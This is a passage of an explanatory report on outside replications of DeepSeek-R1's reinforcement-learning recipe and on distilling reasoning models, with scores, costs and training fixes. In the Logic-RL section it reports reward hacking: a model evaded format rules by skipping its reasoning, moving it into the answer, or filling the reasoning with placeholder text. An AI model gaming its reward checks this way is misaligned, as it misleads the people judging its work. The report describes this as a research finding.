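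OpenAI hid its algorithm and the chains of thought, but by announcing o1 it told competitors that large-scale reinforcement learning on such chains worked. A laboratory that knows a method can work has more reason to continue after early failures, as DeepSeek did when its experiments with small models failed. GRPO and rule-based rewards had also already been published.

Still, the timing is weaker evidence than it first seems. Laboratories mostly don't publish their failures, so nobody knows how many tried the same thing without success. The successes may not have been fully independent either, since researchers read the same papers and change employers, and Huang and colleagues had just shown how easily a developer could learn from o1's visible answers. It is also unclear from the reports whether anyone rediscovered OpenAI's method or found a different one that works about as well.

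A later case makes copying look less necessary. In June 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) described MAI-Thinking-1, a model with 35 billion active parameters that scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025. The company says it trained the model from scratch, without distillation from other developers' models. This suggests that a company with enough money can reach a high level from public ideas and its own data, though here too the only evidence that it used no one else's outputs is the developer's word. The case is weak evidence of how long secrecy protected o1, because by then Microsoft could draw on well over a year of published recipes.

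DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Microsoft all train their own large base models. Lambert had been wrong in September 2024 about search and process reward models, but he had also predicted that only a few organisations could afford the reinforcement learning, and the first successes fit that prediction. These successes show that OpenAI's secrecy delayed well-equipped competitors by only a few months. In January 2025 it was still unclear whether a university group could do the same with a downloaded base model and a few dozen processors.

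## Replication runs by outside groups

The first outside results appeared within a week of R1's release. On 25 January 2025, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published a small replication that used a 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 mathematics problems. They had done many of the experiments before R1 came out. Larger projects followed in February and March. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this work, compares fifteen outside projects that ran the reinforcement learning step themselves. These groups had R1's paper and weights but not its training code or questions, so their results are a fair test of how much others could reproduce from the published description.

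### Puzzles and small base models

The cheapest run, *TinyZero*, cost less than $30, according to Hugging Face's *Open-R1* update of early February. Pan, Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A program can check any solution instantly. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, said the model learned to check its own attempts and search among alternatives, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*.

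TinyZero's cost isn't comparable to the roughly $202,000 DeepSeek spent on its R1-Zero run, because TinyZero learned one narrow game and R1-Zero could solve most AIME problems. TinyZero is still useful evidence that training a model to check its work by rewarding it doesn't require a giant model or a large budget.

In March 2025, Zeng, Huang and colleagues extended their experiment to ten base models from four families (*SimpleRL-Zoo*). Every run used GRPO, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with easier problems for weaker models. According to the project's code page, *simpleRL reason*, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter runs took about 15 hours on 16 H100 processors, and the 32-billion-parameter run took a day and a half on 64. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, those 240 and roughly 2,300 GPU-hours would have cost about $480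 and $4,600.

All ten models improved their average scores, but their gains on hard problems varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B rose from 4.5 to 27.2 percent on AIME 2024. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 39.7 to 79.2 percent on the school math problems of GSM8K but stayed at 0.2 percent on AIME. Some of the gain on easy problems probably came from learning to finish an answer properly, since base models often run on without stopping. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to the Llama model, reached 15.6 percent on AIME, so DeepSeek's own early failures with small models may have been partly due to which models it used, not just their size.

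Zeng and colleagues think the Qwen models are unrepresentative. Alibaba used a lot of synthetic text in pretraining, and its base models follow instructions and check their work before any reinforcement learning. The team used GPT-4o to look for such habits in the models' answers. In Qwen2.5-7B and 32B they were common from the start and barely increased. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost none of the answers to about half. The trained Mistral model also scored 13 to 30 points higher than its base version in pass@k, for every k up to 128. From this one model's results on two small exams, Zeng and colleagues conclude that training did more than change how often the model gives answers it could already produce.

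The runs were also easy to break. On problems from the three hardest MATH levels, Mistral's older 7-billion-parameter model almost never earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed when answers in the wrong format were penalized, because the penalty punished correct reasoning along with the bad formatting. Training was unstable with groups of 1 or 4 answers per question, and groups of 32 ended up scoring about 6 points higher than groups of 8. Mistral-Small-24B averaged 49.6 percent over six benchmarks when reinforcement learning began from the base model, but only 34.0 percent when it followed 4,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions.

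*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) left mathematics out of the training set. The team, mostly at Microsoft Research Asia and the investment firm Ubiquant, used fewer than 5,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver has to work out who is who. A program generates the puzzles, so the researchers could set the difficulty by changing the number of characters. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

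The model's accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19 to 89 percent, compared with 81 percent for R1 and 42 percent for o1. On eight-character puzzles, it rose from 1 to 67 percent, although training had covered only three to seven characters. The model also improved on mathematics contests, with relative gains of 125 percent on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and 38 percent on problems from the easier AMC contest. For a small model that solves few AIME problems, more than doubling the score may mean only a handful of extra solutions, but any gain is interesting because the training data contained no mathematics problems.

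Xie and colleagues had to tighten their format rules several times because the model kept finding ways around them. It skipped the reasoning, moved it into the answer section, or filled the reasoning section with the words "thinking process here". This is reward hacking against a fixed rule instead of a learned scorer. The group also looked for the sudden "aha moment" that DeepSeek had described. Words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more frequent, and some reflective behaviour was present by the tenth training step.

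### Starting from R1's smaller copies

Other groups began with the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, which were much stronger starting points than ordinary base models.

The Agentica Project built DeepScaleR from the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Training it with GRPO on about 40,000 contest problems raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.9 to 43.1 percent, according to Zhang and colleagues. The project titled its report "Surpassing O1-Preview with a 1.5B Model", although OpenAI had reported a higher score for o1-preview, 44.6 percent. DeepScaleR's score was still remarkable for a model small enough to run on a laptop.

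The Chinese developer Skywork applied the same approach to larger copies. Its Skywork-OR1 data combined about 105,000 mathematics problems with 13,700 programming tasks. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 72.6 to 79.7 percent on AIME 2024, just below R1's 79.8. A 7-billion-parameter version specialised for mathematics improved from 55.5 to 69.8 percent on the same test.

The size of these gains depends on who measured the starting models. When Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) project tested DeepSeek's copies with 64 answers per problem, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 percent, compared with the 72.6 DeepSeek reported, and the 7-billion model scored 50.8, compared with 55.5. The 1.5-billion model did slightly better than DeepSeek had reported. Hugging Face attributes these differences to the number of answers sampled. They matter when comparing training methods whose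 scores are a few points apart, but they are too small to cancel Skywork's or DeepScaleR's improvements.

### DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run as a yardstick

The best test of the published recipe comes from two groups that used Qwen2.5-32B, the publicly available base model on which DeepSeek's run had reached 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. Because both groups started from the same model as DeepSeek, either would have to suspect its method or data if it scored much lower.

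*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached 48.1 percent. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from several university groups and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached 50 percent. Both teams released their code and training problems. The following table compares their runs with the smaller ones.

| Run | Starting model | Problems | Hardware or cost | AIME 2024, before → after (%) |
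|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown puzzles | under $30 | – |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Llama-3.1-8B | 8,000 | – | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,000 | 16 H100s, 15 hours | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Mistral-Small-24B | 8,000 | – | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-32B | 8,000 | 64 H100s, 1.5 days | 4.5 → 27.2 |
| Logic-RL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | under 5,000 logic puzzles | – | logic puzzles: 19 → 89 |
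| DeepScaleR | R1 copy, 1.5B | 40,000 | – | 28.9 → 43.1 |
| Skywork-OR1 | R1 copy, 32B | 119,000 | – | 72.6 → 79.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | – | 4.5 → 48.1 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | – | near 0 → 50 |
| DeepSeek's own run | Qwen2.5-32B | – | – | 4.5 → 47.0 |

(The starting score of 4.5 for the last and third-last rows is Zeng and colleagues' measurement of the same base model.)

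Both leads over DeepSeek on AIME amount to less than one problem, so neither means much by itself. On MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored about half a point higher than DeepSeek's model, which is again a tie. Still, the two results show that outsiders could match DeepSeek's run without DeepSeek's data or code.

Both papers also claim efficiency. Hu and colleagues say they needed a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, and Yu and colleagues say they needed half. But the number of answers used per step varies. Open-Reasoner-Zero sampled 64 answers to each of 128 questions per step, so its 1,200 steps used about 9.8 million answers. DeepSeek ran somewhat more than 10,000 steps. If each used 512 answers, as in the R1-Zero run, the total was a little over 5 million. By this count, Open-Reasoner-Zero used nearly twice as many answers as DeepSeek. DAPO also used 512 answers per update,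 so half the steps meant about half the answers, not counting those it sampled and discarded.

The scores may not fully reflect skill that carries over to new problems. Yu and colleagues used AIME 2024 both to compare versions of their method and to report the final result, which tends to inflate the best version's score. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 36.0 percent on AIME 2025, 12 points lower than on AIME 2024. But Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview fell even further, from 50.0 to 33.5 percent, so the later exam may have been harder for models of this kind.

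The two teams reached similar results with different methods. Hu and colleagues used standard PPO, with its separate value model, instead of GRPO, and dropped the penalty for drifting from the original model. Two PPO settings, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, mattered a great deal. They normally shrink the influence of a reward on tokens that came long before it. The team switched this discounting off by setting both to 1, so the first token of a long solution gets as much credit for the final answer as the last. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, a common choice, training became unstable. The team finished with 100 training steps on about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

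Yu and colleagues started with plain GRPO and got 30 percent, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. Other groups were having similar trouble, and the team suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details. The team then identified the faults in its own run and published a fix for each.

### Collapsing variety and the clip

One fault was a loss of variety in the model's answers. The team tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly, and the answers within some groups became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare.

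The team traced this to the clip. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token's probability can rise to at most 1.2 times its earlier value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach that limit, which would be 1.08, but a rare token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Training can therefore strengthen tokens that are already likely much faster than it can encourage an unusual step that happened to work.

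DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, sets separate limits on increases and decreases in a token's probability. It raises the upper limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. Entropy recovered, and the AIME score rose by 2 points.

DeepSeek later disclosed that it used a clip setting of 10 in one stage of R1's training. This supports the team's suspicion that details were missing, although DeepSeek did not say that the setting explained the result on the 32-billion-parameter model.

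Hu and colleagues did not need this fix. They updated their model only once per batch of answers, so the model being updated was always the one that had generated the batch, and the clip had no effect. The ByteDance team made 16 updates per batch, which reuses samples that take a lot of compute to generate but lets the model drift away from the version that generated them.

### Wasted batches

As a model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt, and with GRPO it learns nothing from those questions. Yu and colleagues saw the share of such questions rise throughout training, which left fewer useful questions in each batch and made the updates noisier.

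Their second repair, dynamic sampling, works as follows:

1. The system samples 16 answers for each question in a batch.
2. It discards every question with 0 or 16 correct answers.
3. It draws further questions and samples answers to them until the batch is full of questions with mixed results.
4. Only then does it update the model.

Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain, from 42 to 50 percent. It needs more samples per update, but it didn't make training much slower. Generating a batch takes about as long as generating its longest answers, so extra questions add little time. The model also needed fewer updates to reach a given score.

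PPO avoids some of this waste but requires the extra network. It compares each answer with a predicted reward, so the model can still learn from a question when every answer is right.

### Runaway length

These groups wanted long chains of thought, but answers can also grow longer without getting better. Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model filled its answers with multilingual gibberish until it hit the token limit. On a graph of average length, this looked much like the growth DeepSeek had reported for R1-Zero. Xie and colleagues compared two of their runs, which used different settings and problems. In one, answers grew steadily longer with no gain in accuracy, and in the other, accuracy improved while answers got slightly shorter.

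DAPO deals with length in two ways. The first concerns how training averages over tokens. The original GRPO and DAPO both add up a contribution from every token in the group, but they weight the tokens differently. If $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, each token of that answer has the weight

$$w_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G\,|o_i|}\qquad\text{or}\qquad w^{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{1}{|o_1| + |o_2| + \dots + |o_G|}.$$

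GRPO gives each answer in a group equal weight, whatever its length. If one answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, a token in the long answer counts for a ninth as much as a token in the short one. As a result, the model learns little from good reasoning in long answers and is barely penalized for repetitive padding in them. DAPO weights every token equally instead. This added only 1 point on AIME, but Yu and colleagues kept it because training became more stable and answer length grew more steadily.

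The second measure deals with answers that run into the token limit. The software cuts them off, finds no final answer and marks them wrong, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. The team first excluded these answers from the update, which raised the score from 30 to 36 percent. It then added a gradual length penalty, which raised the score by another 3 points. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer normally receives a reward of 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the interval, receives 0.5.

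The team added its changes one after another, so the gain credited to each depends on the order. Dynamic sampling, for instance, came last and might have produced a smaller gain if added directly to plain GRPO. The overall rise from 30 to 50 percent is more convincing than the gains credited to individual changes, especially since some of those amount to less than one AIME problem.

### The two biases that Dr. GRPO removes

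Zichen Liu and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues summarise, argued that GRPO's formula contains two biases. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), mainly removes two divisions from the formula.

The length bias comes from the same division by $|o_i|$ that DAPO changed, but Liu's group emphasised that it favours short answers when they are correct and long answers when they are wrong. The division reinforces each token of a correct answer more strongly when the answer is short. It also gives a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets, so training favours longer wrong answers. Some of the growth in answer length that people took for deeper thinking may therefore have come from the formula. Dr. GRPO drops the division, and Zhang and colleagues report that it uses fewer tokens without reasoning less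 well.

The difficulty bias comes from dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO uses only

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

The standard deviation is largest when half the answers are correct and shrinks as the results become lopsided. In a group of 8, it is 0.50 with four correct answers and 0.33 with one or seven. Dividing by it raises the weight of these lopsided questions about 1.5 times relative to the balanced ones. The extra weight could be useful for a question with one correct answer, since a rare success is informative, but it is harder to justify for a question the model already gets right seven times out of eight.

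Liu's group used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model also used in the Hong Kong experiments, and reached 43.3 percent on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues list 36.7 percent for the Hong Kong group's first model from the same base. The scores differ by two problems, and both correspond to whole numbers of problems, as scores from a single attempt would. Single attempts are unreliable. In a later run by Zeng and colleagues on this base, the trained model scored 40.0 percent on one attempt but averaged 24.0 percent over 32. The benchmark evidence for Dr. GRPO is therefore weaker than the argument for it. Zeng's team, like Liu's, had left out the length division, because the training software they adapted omitted it by default.

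### Open problem sets

These groups' problem sets soon became a shared resource. A survey by Zhang and colleagues lists sixteen problem sets for reinforcement learning that anyone can download. The mathematics sets range from about 1,000 to 773,000 problems and include DeepScaleR (40,000), Big-Math (251,000), and DeepMath-103K, from the Chinese company Tencent. The code sets range from 10,000 to 484,000 tasks and include tests for checking solutions.

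Most of the work in building such a set is removing unsuitable problems. Groups drop proofs because a program can't easily check them, and multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer. Several groups had a model attempt each problem and removed those it always solved. They also removed those it never solved, partly because GRPO gets no training signal from them and partly because the DeepScaleR team found that such problems often have a wrong or uncheckable answer.

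Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. In one example, the original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The revised problem states that the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k + m + n$, which is 19. A simple program can compare whole numbers without mistakes, so the model being trained rarely loses reward for a correct answer in an unexpected format.

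It is less clear how many problems a group needs. Hu and colleagues found that training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH set soon stopped helping, while their larger and more varied set kept improving the model. Yet DAPO scored slightly higher with 17,000 problems than Open-Reasoner-Zero did with 129,000. Zeng's team had much weaker results with the same base model and 8,000 problems, but they also trained for only about 100 steps, so the small problem set may not be the reason. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems for R1, fewer than several of the open sets contain. Because DeepSeek withheld its questions, other groups had to spend some weeks collecting and cleaning their own, but after that the missing data was not much of an obstacle.

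The problem sets overlap. Many draw on a collection called NuminaMath, and 72,000 of Open-Reasoner-Zero's problems came from a set that Hugging Face had published in February. A wrong answer or a leaked test question in one source can therefore affect many models. Light-R1, another replication, found that several open collections of worked solutions contained parts of MATH-500, which nearly all these projects used as a test.

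### Open-R1's three steps

Hugging Face's Open-R1 project had the broadest plan, which was to rebuild R1's whole training process after pretraining. First, it would reproduce DeepSeek's small imitation models using reasoning collected from R1. Second, it would repeat the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero with new problem sets. Third, it would train a base model in several stages, as DeepSeek had done for R1.

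After a week, Hugging Face had confirmed most of DeepSeek's MATH-500 scores for the small models and added GRPO to TRL, its public training library. It had also found that R1's long answers, which averaged about 6,000 tokens and sometimes exceeded 20,000, were slow to collect. R1 fit on 16 H100 processors, but with so little spare memory that it could generate only 8 answers at a time, so the team moved to 32 processors. The team expected long answers to make GRPO training difficult too, because the update step has to hold them in memory.

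The team finished the first step on 26 May 2025, when it released 350,000 checked solutions from R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them. That model scored 52.7 percent on AIME 2024, against 51.3 percent for DeepSeek's equivalent model in the same tests. It was slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench but 4.5 points behind on MATH-500.

Hugging Face's repository does not show that the second or third step was completed. In May 2026 its latest news item was the announcement from a year earlier, and the page still described the project as a work in progress. The repository does contain a working GRPO script, with example settings for small models. By the time the first step was done, StepFun and ByteDance had each published a version of the second step on a 32-billion-parameter model, so Hugging Face had less reason to use its own processors on it. None of the seven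 groups attempted the third step in full.

### How much of R1 the outside groups recovered

Outside groups repeated the reinforcement learning step within weeks. The ByteDance paper appeared on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1. Some teams were small, with six authors on the TinyZero and Open-Reasoner-Zero papers and seven on SimpleRL-Zoo, but the ByteDance paper has more than thirty. Companies achieved all of the highest scores. In early 2025, a university group with 64 processors could make the method work and study it, but could not match DeepSeek's own result on the same base model.

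No group that started from a Qwen2.5 base model came near R1's 79.8 percent on AIME 2024. The best such result in the survey is 60.4 percent, from VAPO, a later version of PPO that uses two of DAPO's fixes. Skywork did reach R1's level, but it started from a model that had already learned to imitate R1, so its score is evidence more of how well outsiders could build on DeepSeek's work than of how well they could do without it. None of the seven groups repeated the R1-Zero run on DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model, although its weights were public. Much larger runs came later, including *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies the method to a trillion-parameter model.

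Fourteen of the fifteen projects in the survey also depended on Alibaba's pretraining, since they started from a Qwen model or a descendant of one. Later experiments cast doubt on what gains on Qwen models mean. The exception was the phone maker Xiaomi, which trained its own 7-billion-parameter base model, MiMo, and took it to 56.4 percent on AIME 2024 with GRPO and 130,000 problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7-billion-parameter model, trained from a Qwen base on nearly as many problems, reached 17.9 percent. The two runs differed in more than the base model, but the size of the gap suggests that much of a model's reasoning performance was determined before its reasoning training began.

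## Training on a stronger model's written reasoning

In the Hong Kong group's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.2 percent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek trained the same base model to imitate R1's written solutions, the model scored 50.4 percent. The comparison isn't controlled, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples and the Hong Kong group used 8,000 problems. But the gap helps explain why so many groups turned to distillation in 2025.

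### How distillation works

The developer needs access to a strong reasoning model (the teacher) and a weaker model to train (the student). There are four steps:

1. Collect problems, usually in mathematics and programming, with answers that a program can check.
2. Give each problem to the teacher and save its whole chain of thought along with the final answer. Many groups sample several solutions per problem.
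3. Check the final answers and discard the solutions that got them wrong.
4. Fine-tune the student to reproduce the saved text.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid q,\, c_{<t})\right]$$

where $q$ is the problem, $c$ is the teacher's solution, $c_t$ is its $t$-th token and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. The loss is low when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. A 5,000-token solution therefore provides 5,000 small corrections, while reinforcement learning provides one reward for the whole answer. The student can also learn from problems it never solves, which GRPO can't use.

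This kind of distillation needs the teacher's text but not its weights, so it works through a paid service as long as the service shows the reasoning.

Checking the answers can be difficult. When the US company Bespoke Labs collected solutions from R1, a rule-based check accepted only 25 percent of them, according to Zhang and colleagues. The share rose to 73 percent when GPT-4o-mini checked the mathematics answers instead. Many of the rejected solutions were presumably correct but in a format the rules didn't cover.

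### R1's distilled models

DeepSeek distilled R1 with the same 804,745 examples it had used in the third stage of R1's training. They included 395,000 in mathematics, 211,000 in programming and 178,000 on general tasks such as writing. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03 percent of the text used to pretrain V3-Base. The reasoning solutions came from an intermediate version of R1, so the teacher was slightly weaker than the finished model.

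DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on this set for two or three passes and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives the percentage scores reported in *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
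| Distilled, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did much worse on science questions and code. A model that small can evidently learn a way of working through contest problems without gaining a large model's broader knowledge.

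The models in the two 32-billion-parameter rows were both trained from Qwen2.5-32B. Distillation beat reinforcement learning by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 points on LiveCodeBench. Outside groups later got higher scores with reinforcement learning on this base model, but even VAPO's AIME score was 12 points below the distilled model's.

Distillation was probably much cheaper too. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run needed roughly five million sampled answers. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model for two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens would take roughly 1,400 to 2,000 GPU-hours at the processor speed implied by V3's training figures. That is about $3,000 to $4,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

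This estimate leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which DeepSeek had to do first. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that distillation is the more economical way to improve a small model, but that going beyond existing abilities may require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs. Developers can also combine distillation and reinforcement learning, as Skywork did with the distilled 32-billion-parameter model.

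### The open datasets

DeepSeek didn't publish its 800,000 examples, but anyone could collect new ones from R1. Bespoke Labs published a set of 17,000 within two days of R1's release. It followed Sky-T1, which had collected 17,000 solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview earlier in January. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 when trained on Sky-T1's examples and 63.3 percent when trained on Bespoke's, so using R1 as the teacher seems to have made a large difference.

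The table below lists the main sets. Unless noted otherwise, the students are Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

| Dataset | Examples | Teacher | Student | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | R1 | 7B / 32B | 20.0 / 63.3 |
| s1K | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 32B | 50.0 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | R1 | 32B | 56.7 |
| LIMO | 817 | R1 and others | 32B | 57.1 |
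| OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000 | R1 | 7B / 32B | 31.3 / 68.0 |
| OpenThoughts2-1M | 1 million | R1 | 7B | 60.7 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | 7B | 69.0 |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | R1 | 32B | 73.0 |
| OpenR1-Math | 220,000 | R1 | 7B (mathematics version) | 36.7 |
| AM | 1.4 million | R1 | 32B / 72B (base models) | 72.7 / 76.5 |

These scores mostly come from each project's own tests, and other groups' measurements can be very different. The LIMO team tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts-114K and got 50.2 percent, compared with 68.0 in the table. Even the untrained 32-billion-parameter student scored 16.5 percent in the LIMO team's tests and 26.7 in the s1 team's. The table shows that all these datasets helped, but it isn't reliable enough to rank those with similar scores.

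### Why a thousand examples could go so far

The two smallest sets are the most surprising. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,000 questions and a solution to each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which showed its reasoning. They removed questions that either of two ordinary Qwen models could answer, then picked 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about 7 GPU-hours.

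The team tested its selection of examples by training on other sets. A model trained on a random 1,000 examples scored 36.7 percent on AIME, compared with 50.0 percent for the model trained on the chosen 1,000. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3 percent, a gain of one problem. With only 30 problems on the exam, the team's 95 percent interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit from the extra data.

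Muennighoff and colleagues also made the finished model reason for longer. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the marker that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait". This raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, a gain of two problems. Gains levelled off after about six interventions, and too many could send the model into a loop.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind *O1 Replication Journey*, reported a score of 57.1 percent after training on 817 examples. The team started from tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. The solutions to these problems came from human experts, R1 and other models, and the team chose the best organised ones with the most frequent checks of earlier steps.

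Both teams think the student already had the necessary mathematics from pretraining and only needed to learn how to use it in a long solution. Ye and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the same 817 examples. Qwen1.5 scored 10.0 percent on AIME, and Qwen2.5 scored 57.1 percent. The models have the same architecture, but Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on better data, particularly in mathematics and code. This is strong evidence that a small set of examples works only on a well-pretrained student, although it doesn't show which part of the newer pretraining mattered.

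Other results suggest that such a student learns the form of a long solution more than its content. By the s1 team's grading, only 53.6 percent of its 1,000 training solutions were correct. But when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 100,000 conventional worked solutions from NuminaMath, its AIME score fell from 16.5 to 6.5 percent. They also sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades by quality, and training on the best grade produced an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

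Still, finding the 817 examples took more work than their number suggests, because the group ran strong models on a much larger pool of problems to select them. A small set also does not match a large one. In 32-billion-parameter student models, the first thousand examples raised AIME scores from about 20 percent to between 50 and 57 percent, and the largest sets raised them to about 73 percent.

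Smaller student models seem to need more examples. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model did better when trained on its large datasets than on s1K-1.1 or LIMO. When data is scarce, reinforcement learning may be the better choice for models of this size. *LIMR* (2025) reports that it was particularly effective for smaller models with limited data, and that training on 1,389 well-chosen problems matched or beat training on the full 8,523. Llama-3.1-8B's jump to 50.4 percent suggests that enough examples can make up for a lot of missing preparation.

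### What makes a good set of examples

The OpenThoughts project, a collaboration led by US universities and Bespoke Labs, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which data choices matter. In most of them, Guha and colleagues changed one step of the procedure, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They judged each version by the model's average score on eight tests in mathematics, code and science.

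Several standard practices turned out not to help:

- Removing wrong answers brought no clear gain. For mathematics, a random selection of solutions averaged 41.6 percent, and solutions that a GPT model had approved averaged 40.0.
- Drawing on many sources of questions made the model worse. The two best sources of programming questions gave an average of 41.3 percent, and the top 16 gave 36.4.
- R1 was not the best teacher. Solutions from QwQ-32B, a later Alibaba model, gave averages 1.9 points higher for code and 2.6 points higher for mathematics, although R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions.

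The finding on wrong answers fits the s1 team's experience. It also marks a difference from reinforcement learning, where the check is the only source of information about what to reinforce. In distillation, a strong teacher has already done most of the filtering, so the method is easier to extend to subjects without answer keys.

Choosing harder questions did help, as did taking 16 solutions to each question instead of finding 16 times as many questions. The resulting set of 1.2 million examples raised the 7-billion-parameter student to 69.0 percent on AIME 2024. The student also did well on tests that the team had kept aside until the end, scoring 53.3 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0 percent for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. AM's 1.4 million examples raised the same student to only 28.3 percent on AIME 2024, so size doesn't explain the difference between the two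 large sets.

One of the reported leads over DeepSeek's model depends heavily on which score is used for that model. Guha and colleagues measured a 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond, where they scored DeepSeek's model at 33.2 percent. DeepSeek reported 49.1 percent, which would reduce the lead to under 5 points.

The project then moved on to agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-Agent*, a collection from December 2025, includes 15,200 examples for imitation and 728 for reinforcement learning. In 2026, training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on a larger set of 100,000 examples raised its average on seven agent benchmarks to 44.8 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier agent model with open data. The same basic method thus still works on the kind of task developers now care about most, though these models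 fail more often than they succeed.

### Where the gains stop

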